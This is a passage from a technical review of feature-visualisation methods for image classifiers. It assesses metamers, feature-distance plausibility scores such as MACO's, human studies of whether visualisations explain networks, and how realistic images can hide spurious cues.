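where $x_t$ is the photograph, $g$ gives its representation, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regulariser like those used in feature visualisation. They tried three versions. With no regulariser, a standard ResNet50 produced images close to noise. With one that favours smooth images and combines the Fourier method's boost to low frequencies with random transformations, some of the photograph's colours and patterns appeared. With one that rewards looking different from the photograph, even adversarially trained networks produced images that looked nothing like it.

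The last version matters most for the plausibility score. In every network they tested, they found images that looked different but had matching representations. Adversarial training makes such images less likely to turn up without a deliberate search, but doesn't remove them.

Feather and colleagues also tested a smoothness penalty. It made metamers from a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did, and tended to make the activations match less well. MACO's fixed frequency magnitudes probably have a similar effect, because they exclude many of the noisiest images that could match a photograph's features. A MACO image with a small distance is therefore less likely to look like static than an unconstrained metamer.

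### Other networks as observers

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. For metamers from 219 stages of various image networks, other networks' accuracy closely followed people's. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the images depend on quirks of a single network, and suggest using other networks to find the ones people won't recognise.

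*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) repeated the metamer procedure with the original code, using twelve networks as observers. Recognition again fell sharply for late-layer metamers of standard networks.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) asked whether matching several networks at once would remove the quirks of individual networks. They optimised each image for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, for 40,000 steps in total. Metamers that matched a late layer of a single network were unrecognisable, but those that matched the late layers of four convolutional networks together were recognisable and looked more natural.

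This supports scoring visualisations with more than one network, but the choice of networks still matters. Metamers from groups of standard vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Lukas and colleagues are less clear about adversarially trained transformers. They say in their introduction that the metamers from these groups looked natural but scored low on recognition, but in their results they say that the metamers were consistently recognisable. They also measured recognition with classifiers instead of people. This is a reasonable substitute because classifier and human recognition were closely related in the earlier experiments, but it isn't an independent test of human perception.

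The relationship between feature similarity and people's judgements can also reverse depending on how the images were made. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) compared generated scenes with their originals in a network whose layers resemble stages of the human visual system. Some scenes were generated from the places where a viewer had looked in the original, and others from random places. When the features were more similar, people were more likely to judge a scene based on the viewer's gaze "same" as the original, but less likely to judge a scene based on random places "same".

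### Feature distance against judgements of realism

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) found that distance and apparent realism can disagree even for images that, unlike metamers, were not optimised to match features. They used six programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars on clear days. Two programs applied fixed rules, such as lowering the brightness, and four were generative image editors.

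For each condition $k$, they measured the distance from an edited image to real photographs as

$$d_{\text{rel}} = d_k - d_0$$

where $d_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance to photographs taken in that condition and $d_0$ is the distance to photographs from all four conditions together. The subtraction reduces the influence of features that all driving scenes share. Most of the results below use features from CLIP. A jury of three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, also accepted or rejected each edited image.

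Jury acceptance and feature distance agreed on the main comparison. The jury accepted 63 to 95 per cent of images from the generative editors and about a quarter of those from the rule-based programs, and the average distances for the rule-based programs were at least twice as large. Feature distance can therefore detect large differences in realism.

The distance and the jury agreed less well on individual editors. OpenAI's editor had the smallest average distance, 46.5, but came third with the jury, which accepted 86 per cent of its images. Qwen's had a distance of 53.7 and an acceptance rate of 95 per cent. The mismatch probably arose because the jury judged more than realism. It also had to reject images in which the editor had changed the scene, for example by removing a car, and the distance wasn't designed to detect such changes. Of the classified reasons for rejecting OpenAI's images,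 74 per cent mentioned only these changes.

Night scenes are better evidence:

| | Average distance | Accepted by the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Real night photographs | 2.0 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 130.3 | 84% |
| Gemini | 135.0 | 96% |
| Qwen | 185.0 | 96% |
| Flux | 219.8 | 18% |

Qwen's images were more than 90 times as far away as real photographs, yet the jury accepted almost all of them. Some nearly or completely black images from Flux had distances of 92 to 142, smaller than the 337 to 406 for convincing night scenes from Gemini and Qwen with street lamps and headlights. All three judges rejected the black images and accepted the night scenes. Ruck and colleagues suggest that overall darkness dominated the features, so an image could come closer to real night photographs just by being dark. Similarly, some rejected "rain" images had a blue tint and no rain, but were as close to real rainy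 scenes as real photographs usually are.

Ruck and colleagues picked these examples because the two measures disagreed most on them, so they don't show how common such cases are. The judges aren't a firm standard either, since one accepted 44 per cent of the edited images while the other two accepted 72 and 76 per cent, and no people rated the images. Still, few people would take a black rectangle for a realistic street scene, so the distance is misleading in at least that case.

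A k-NN distance would not necessarily make the same errors, because it doesn't assume that the photographs form a single Gaussian cluster. But if two images differ mainly in details that a layer barely represents, they will be close together in that layer whichever distance is used.

### What follows from a large distance and from a small one

A large distance means that an image's activations in the chosen layer differ from those of every reference photograph. If held-out photographs of the class nearly always have smaller distances, this is good evidence that the network doesn't process the visualisation the way it processes typical images of the class. A large distance can also result from the size of the activations, the preparation of the images or gaps in the reference set, and a researcher can check each of these.

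A small distance is weaker evidence of how an image looks to a person. Feather and colleagues describe an older kind of adversarial image, made by slightly changing a photograph of one class until its activations in a layer match those of a photograph of another class. If the first photograph shows a dog and the second a bus, the altered image still looks like a dog, but in that layer it is far from dog photographs and very close to a bus photograph. Both distances would mislead anyone who used them to judge what a person sees.

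A small distance shows only that the chosen features don't separate the image from at least one photograph. How much this should raise confidence that the image looks natural depends on how often unnatural images also get a small distance:

$$\frac{P(\text{natural} \mid \text{small})}{P(\text{unnatural} \mid \text{small})} = \frac{P(\text{small} \mid \text{natural})}{P(\text{small} \mid \text{unnatural})} \times \frac{P(\text{natural})}{P(\text{unnatural})}$$

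A small distance can be strong evidence that an image is natural when one method produced it, and almost no evidence when another did. Suppose that 95 per cent of natural images of a class have a distance below some threshold. If only 5 per cent of a method's unnatural images also fall below it, a distance below the threshold multiplies the odds that an image is natural by 19. If the method optimises the same features used to measure the distance, and 90 per cent of its unnatural images fall below the threshold, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.06.

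A small distance is at most a necessary condition for the claim that the network processes a visualisation like a photograph of its class. If the claim is true, the distances should fall within the normal range for such photographs in every layer, including the middle ones, so a distance clearly outside that range in any layer counts against it. Normal distances in every layer do not establish the claim, because the nearest photograph may differ from layer to layer, averaging over positions may have removed the difference, or the image may show a cow when the unit responds only to grass.

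## Do more plausible visualisations explain the network better?

Fel and colleagues tested MACO and Fourier visualisations on people as well as with automatic scores. The MACO images were more plausible, and people who saw them were better at predicting how the networks would respond. This is the main evidence that more plausible visualisations are also more useful. But real photographs, which are the most plausible images, don't always help people more than synthetic ones. Some of what a network has learned may also be visible only in an unrealistic image.

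### The MACO experiment

On each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. The participant had to choose the copy that "the machine" favours, meaning the one with the higher logit for some class. Someone who knows which features raise the logit should pick the copy where those features are still visible.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Each person completed 57 trials, one for the logit of each of 19 ImageNet classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT). Three groups saw a grid of four visualisations of the class, made with Fourier, with MACO and its transparency mask, or with MACO without the mask. The control group saw no visualisations.

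One square covered the region that affected the logit most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. In a pilot with 42 people, the second square was placed where it left the logit highest, often on the background, and control participants were right 83 per cent of the time.

The analysis modelled the probability $p$ of a correct answer as

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{visualisation}} + \beta_{\text{network}} + u_{\text{person}} + u_{\text{class}}$$

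where the $u$ terms allow for some people being better at the task and some classes being easier. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A difference of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds of a correct answer. These are the differences between groups:

| | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no visualisation | 0.69 | 2.0 | < .0001 |
| MACO without mask, against no visualisation | 0.92 | 2.5 | < .0001 |
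| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 | .005 |
| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 | < .0001 |
| Fourier, against no visualisation | 0.26 | 1.3 | not significant |

The last difference follows from the others by subtraction. A person who would be right 65 per cent of the time without help would be right about 71 per cent of the time with Fourier images and 79 per cent with masked MACO images.

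Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people and Fourier doesn't. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong. Fourier's estimated gain is about two standard errors above zero and loses significance only after the correction for multiple comparisons, so a small benefit is still quite likely.

The exclusions add some uncertainty. Fel and colleagues removed 17 people, 9 per cent of the sample, who scored significantly below chance. Only about 3 per cent of people who guess would score that low. Some of the 17 probably misread the instructions, but misleading visualisations could also produce such scores. They don't say how many people they removed from each group.

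It is also unclear whether plausibility caused MACO's advantage. All the units stood for classes, so a participant who recognised a peacock in the visualisations could choose the copy where the peacock was easier to see. Outside classifiers recognise MACO's images far more often than Fourier's, and the same may be true of people. A fifth group that saw only the word "peacock" would have shown how much the visualisations add to knowing the class.

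The two MACO groups come closest to isolating the effect of plausibility, because they saw the same images with and without the mask. In the ablation study, the mask improved the plausibility score by 8 per cent. In the human study, people did slightly worse with the mask, though the difference of 0.23 in log-odds wasn't significant. The ablation used FlexiViT, which wasn't in the human study, so these results are only weak evidence that an image can score better without being more useful.

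### Why ViT had the best score and the worst human results

People found ViT the hardest network to predict. Their log-odds of answering correctly were 0.49 lower than for ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. Yet MACO had its best plausibility score on ViT.

Raw distances from different networks aren't comparable, so this is weaker evidence against the score than it looks. Doubling every activation in one layer and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them would double every raw distance in that layer without changing the network's predictions. Normalising each layer would correct for this, but the scores would still depend on how tightly each network clusters its classes.

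The human result may not be due to the visualisations either, because the estimate for ViT averages over all four groups, including the people who saw no visualisations. ViT may respond to parts of an object that people don't expect, which would make its trials harder whatever the reference images looked like.

A fairer test would compare methods within each network. MACO's lead over Fourier in plausibility was largest on ViT, so if plausibility makes visualisations more useful, MACO's advantage with people should also be largest there. The chosen statistical model can't show this because it treats the advantage as the same on every network. Fel and colleagues also fitted a model that let the advantage vary. The two models were almost tied on the Akaike Information Criterion, which balances fit against complexity (11,481 against 11,482, where lower is better). The data therefore give little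 evidence on whether the advantage varies between networks, and they don't directly support the claim that MACO helps with deeper networks where Fourier fails.

### How synthetic images compare with photographs

The simplest alternative to a visualisation is a set of photographs that strongly activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the two for channels inside InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either Fourier visualisations or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the channel more.

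In the first experiment, ten people were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with visualisations. Without either, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, which had 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 91 against 72 per cent. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others, and channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret gave nearly the same results as random ones.

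Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because the questions also use photographs. If a channel responds to feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a participant can choose the new photograph with a bird without knowing that feathers matter. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a task that uses two copies of one photograph. Both copies show the same bird, so participants can't choose between them just by recognising a bird. The MACO study later adapted this task.

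The experiment covered 18 InceptionV1 channels, with 50 people in each of five groups. Accuracy was about 67 per cent with Fourier visualisations, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other natural references, and 60 per cent with no references. The group that saw five photographs and four visualisations together did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given 63 per cent, so people shown photographs or visualisations did only slightly better than this simple rule.

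Photographs no longer had an advantage when the task was about which part of an image mattered. If only plausibility counted, they should have done better here too. But accuracy was low for everyone, which left little room for a difference between the kinds of image.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the earlier task with two different photographs and extended it to nine networks, with about 84 units in each. They left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they had no visualisation method they trusted for those networks. Photographs helped more than visualisations in all seven remaining networks.

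One of their comparisons does suggest that more natural visualisations help. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 should give cleaner, more coherent visualisations than an ordinary one, and people did significantly better with them. But the two networks also have different units, and the adversarially trained network's units may be easier to understand.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also made the task harder for two networks. The original questions used the ImageNet photographs that activated a unit most and least. When the questions instead used photographs from near the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell close to chance with visualisations as explanations and also dropped sharply with photographs as explanations. People had therefore learned what activates a unit most strongly without learning much about its usual behaviour.

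None of these three studies tested MACO, and the MACO study had no group that saw photographs, so this evidence doesn't show whether MACO visualisations now explain the network as well as natural examples do.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL. In the first, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well visualisations matched a word, and then how well they matched photographs that strongly activate an inner unit. They then described visualisations in their own words. VITAL did best in nearly all cases. Its median similarity score for the descriptions was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

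The first two tasks reward resemblance, which VITAL optimises for. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the class name largely tells them what the image should show, and that showing reference photographs encourages them to look for a visual match. The free descriptions are better evidence that people recognise the images, but recognising an espresso in an image doesn't show that a person knows how the network identifies one.

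The second study had 42 participants and followed the protocol of Zimmermann and Borowski's 2021 experiment and the MACO study. It used four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50:

| | Class units, correct | Inner units, correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These gaps are small. The class percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, so MACO would have got three answers wrong and Fourier four. The inner-unit percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would put VITAL eight correct answers ahead of MACO. Görgün and colleagues report no significance tests and no control group that worked without visualisations. If this version of the task was as easy as the MACO pilot, people might have been right more than 80 per cent of the time without any help.

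DeepInversion got a perfect score in the human test, although CLIP recognised only 30 per cent of its images. The human results therefore don't follow the automatic ones closely, either because people could read images that CLIP couldn't or because the questions were too easy to separate the methods.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a 2026 study in which people had to mark where in an image a hidden visual element was most pronounced. They got three hints, including a synthetic visualisation that the instructions warned might look bizarre. This tests whether people can locate a feature, which is harder than recognising a class. But the visualisation always came with the other two hints, so the study doesn't show how much the visualisation itself contributed, or whether a more realistic one would have helped more.

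### Has anyone checked the score against people's answers?

No published study seems to have correlated plausibility scores with human accuracy image by image. Researchers have checked other automatic measures against human data, but those measures rate units or sets of examples rather than the realism of a synthetic image. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, report that their automatic score for how interpretable a unit is correlates well with existing human measurements. The companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that the score reproduces the ranking of networks in the 2023 data. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes a user study that compares human perception with measures such as "clarity", which is how easily a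 person can see the common theme in a set of examples.

The MACO experiment would be a good place to start. Each of its three visualisation groups saw 57 grids, and roughly 43 people answered a question about each grid. For grid $i$, a researcher could average the plausibility scores of its four images, $D_i$, and fit

$$\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta D_i + \beta_{\text{method}} + \beta_{\text{network}} + u_{\text{class}}$$

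A clearly negative $\beta$ would mean that people do better with images closer to real photographs. The method term is essential because, without it, MACO's overall advantage would produce a negative $\beta$ even if plausibility made no difference among MACO's images. Scores would also need calibrating within each network first.

The 2023 experiment offers more data. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released the images for 767 units and over 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Most of those units don't correspond to a class, so the reference set would have to consist of photographs that strongly activate the unit.

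### When a realistic image hides what the network learned

A classifier sometimes relies on a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies the object but isn't part of it. The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google research blog post by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka. Their optimised images of dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

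The arms in the dumbbell image make it more informative, because they show that the network has learned a spurious cue, which its accuracy doesn't reveal. Whether they make the image less plausible depends on the reference set. If most of the dumbbell photographs also contain an arm, an image with arms could score as more plausible than a picture of a dumbbell alone, even though a person might find detached arms absurd.

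ImageNet networks also respond to backgrounds. Görgün and colleagues used CRAFT, a technique that splits a network's activations into recurring patterns, on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For the class "German shepherd", the top five patterns were grass and the dog's face, ear, leg and body. Grass was also among the top five for "rabbit", and water for "bear". This suggests that the background contributes to the network's predictions, though it doesn't prove that a lawn alone would make the network predict a dog.

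A simple model shows why the score can penalise a visualisation for revealing such a cue. Suppose the logit is $a\,s + b\,g$, where $s$ is the amount of dog in the image, $g$ is the amount of grass, and $a$ and $b$ are the network's weights. If the optimiser can use only a limited total, $s^2 + g^2 = 1$, the highest logit is at

$$(s, g) = \frac{(a, b)}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

The visualisation therefore shows dog and grass in proportion to how much the network relies on them. Photographs show them in the proportion in which they occur in the world, say (0.8, 0.6). For a network with weights 4 and 3, the visualisation is also at (0.8, 0.6), so its distance from the photographs is 0. For a network with weights 1 and 3, it is at (0.32, 0.95), a distance of 0.60. Both images are equally faithful, but the one that reveals the network's reliance on grass gets the worse score.

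Fel and colleagues accept that their scores have this problem. A similar limit applies to MACO. If a unit responds to a fine, regular mesh, its ideal visualisation has far more energy at one frequency than an average photograph does. MACO fixes the energy at every frequency, so it could show the mesh only faintly or in a small part of the image.

Some of Fel and colleagues' ViT visualisations contain a less harmful example, "phantom objects" in unexpected colours. They attribute these colours to random colour changes during training that taught the network to ignore hue. The colours look unnatural, but they correctly show that the network doesn't depend on the real ones.

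VITAL directly compares a realistic image with a more faithful one. For the mushroom class "agaric", Görgün and colleagues made one visualisation by matching all activations and another by matching activations in proportion to their contribution to the class score. The first shows a more complete mushroom. In the second, the parts that contribute little fade, and Görgün and colleagues conclude that the network relies only on the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness. For class units, they chose the version that people find easier to read.

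Units that respond to several unrelated things cause a similar problem. Görgün and colleagues found a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Hardly any photographs contain both, so a realistic image would show only one of them. An image that mixed the two would be more complete but less plausible.

### Do unnatural images say anything about natural ones?

A serious argument for preferring plausible visualisations is that people mostly want to know how a network handles ordinary photographs, and an image far from all of them may trigger behaviour that never occurs in use. Borowski and colleagues make this point in defence of testing people on photographs. In their 2021 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues add that knowing where a function reaches its maximum doesn't tell you much about its values elsewhere. This objection applies to the grass example, because a network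 might respond strongly to an image that is almost all grass, yet ordinary photographs of dogs may never contain enough grass to change its prediction.

Defenders of visualisation reply that optimisation separates causes from correlates. A photograph of a bird can't show whether a unit responds to the feathers or the beak, but optimisation should produce a beak only if the beak raises the activation. In the simple model, a feature with zero weight doesn't appear in the visualisation, even if every photograph contains it.

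This reasoning is sound for unconstrained optimisation, but the images people look at also depend on a regulariser. Regularising towards natural images can bring back the correlates that optimisation removed, because beaks and feathers occur together in natural images. The images that best isolate causes may therefore be the hardest for people to interpret.

The 2021 experiment tested the reply directly, since hiding part of a photograph changes what the unit receives while leaving the rest of the scene intact. If visualisations isolate causes and photographs don't, people should do better with visualisations, but they did about equally well with both. This shows that people didn't gain extra causal knowledge from Fourier images, though the images might still contain it. The hidden square was 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of the area of a 224-pixel image. It could cover a dog's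 whole face, so the test was too coarse to show whether people knew that only the eye mattered.

MACO did improve on Fourier in a similar task, so a moderate constraint towards natural images may make the causal information easier to read without removing too much of it. Testing this would require a network with a known spurious cue. One group could see MACO images and another Fourier images or photographs, and each participant would say what the network relies on. In his thesis, Fel suggests repeating the human study with meaningful directions in a network's feature space instead of single units.

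### Why a learned prior can look right whatever the network learned

Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches only by a patch of yellow. Searching a trained generator's outputs for a high goldfinch logit will still return whole birds, because in photographs this yellow usually comes with a beak, wings and a branch. The same search with a classifier that uses the bird's full shape could return nearly the same picture.

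The same point can be made with probabilities. Let $p_G(x)$ be the distribution of pictures the generator produces, and suppose the unit's response $S$ depends only on some feature $u(x)$, such as the amount of yellow. If the method draws pictures with a preference for strong responses, their distribution is

$$p(x) \propto p_G(x)\, e^{S(u(x))}$$

which splits into

$$p(x) = p(u)\; p_G(x \mid u), \qquad p(u) \propto p_G(u)\, e^{S(u)}$$

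The unit affects only $p(u)$, the amount of yellow. Everything else in the picture comes from $p_G(x \mid u)$, which would be the same for any network that responds to $u$. The beak, wings and branch make the image realistic but carry no information about this unit.

Such an image might still do well in the human studies. A participant who sees a whole goldfinch will choose the copy of the photograph in which the bird is visible, and will often be right because the yellow is on the bird. The participant would choose the wrong copy only if the square hid the yellow and left the rest of the bird in view.

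A researcher can check how much a prior contributes by running the same method on a network with random weights. If the images are just as realistic, that realism comes from the prior. A more demanding check is to train two networks on the same classes but add a cue to one network's training photographs, such as a coloured dot in every picture of a goldfinch. A useful method should produce visibly different images for the two networks, even if the dot makes the second network's images less plausible.
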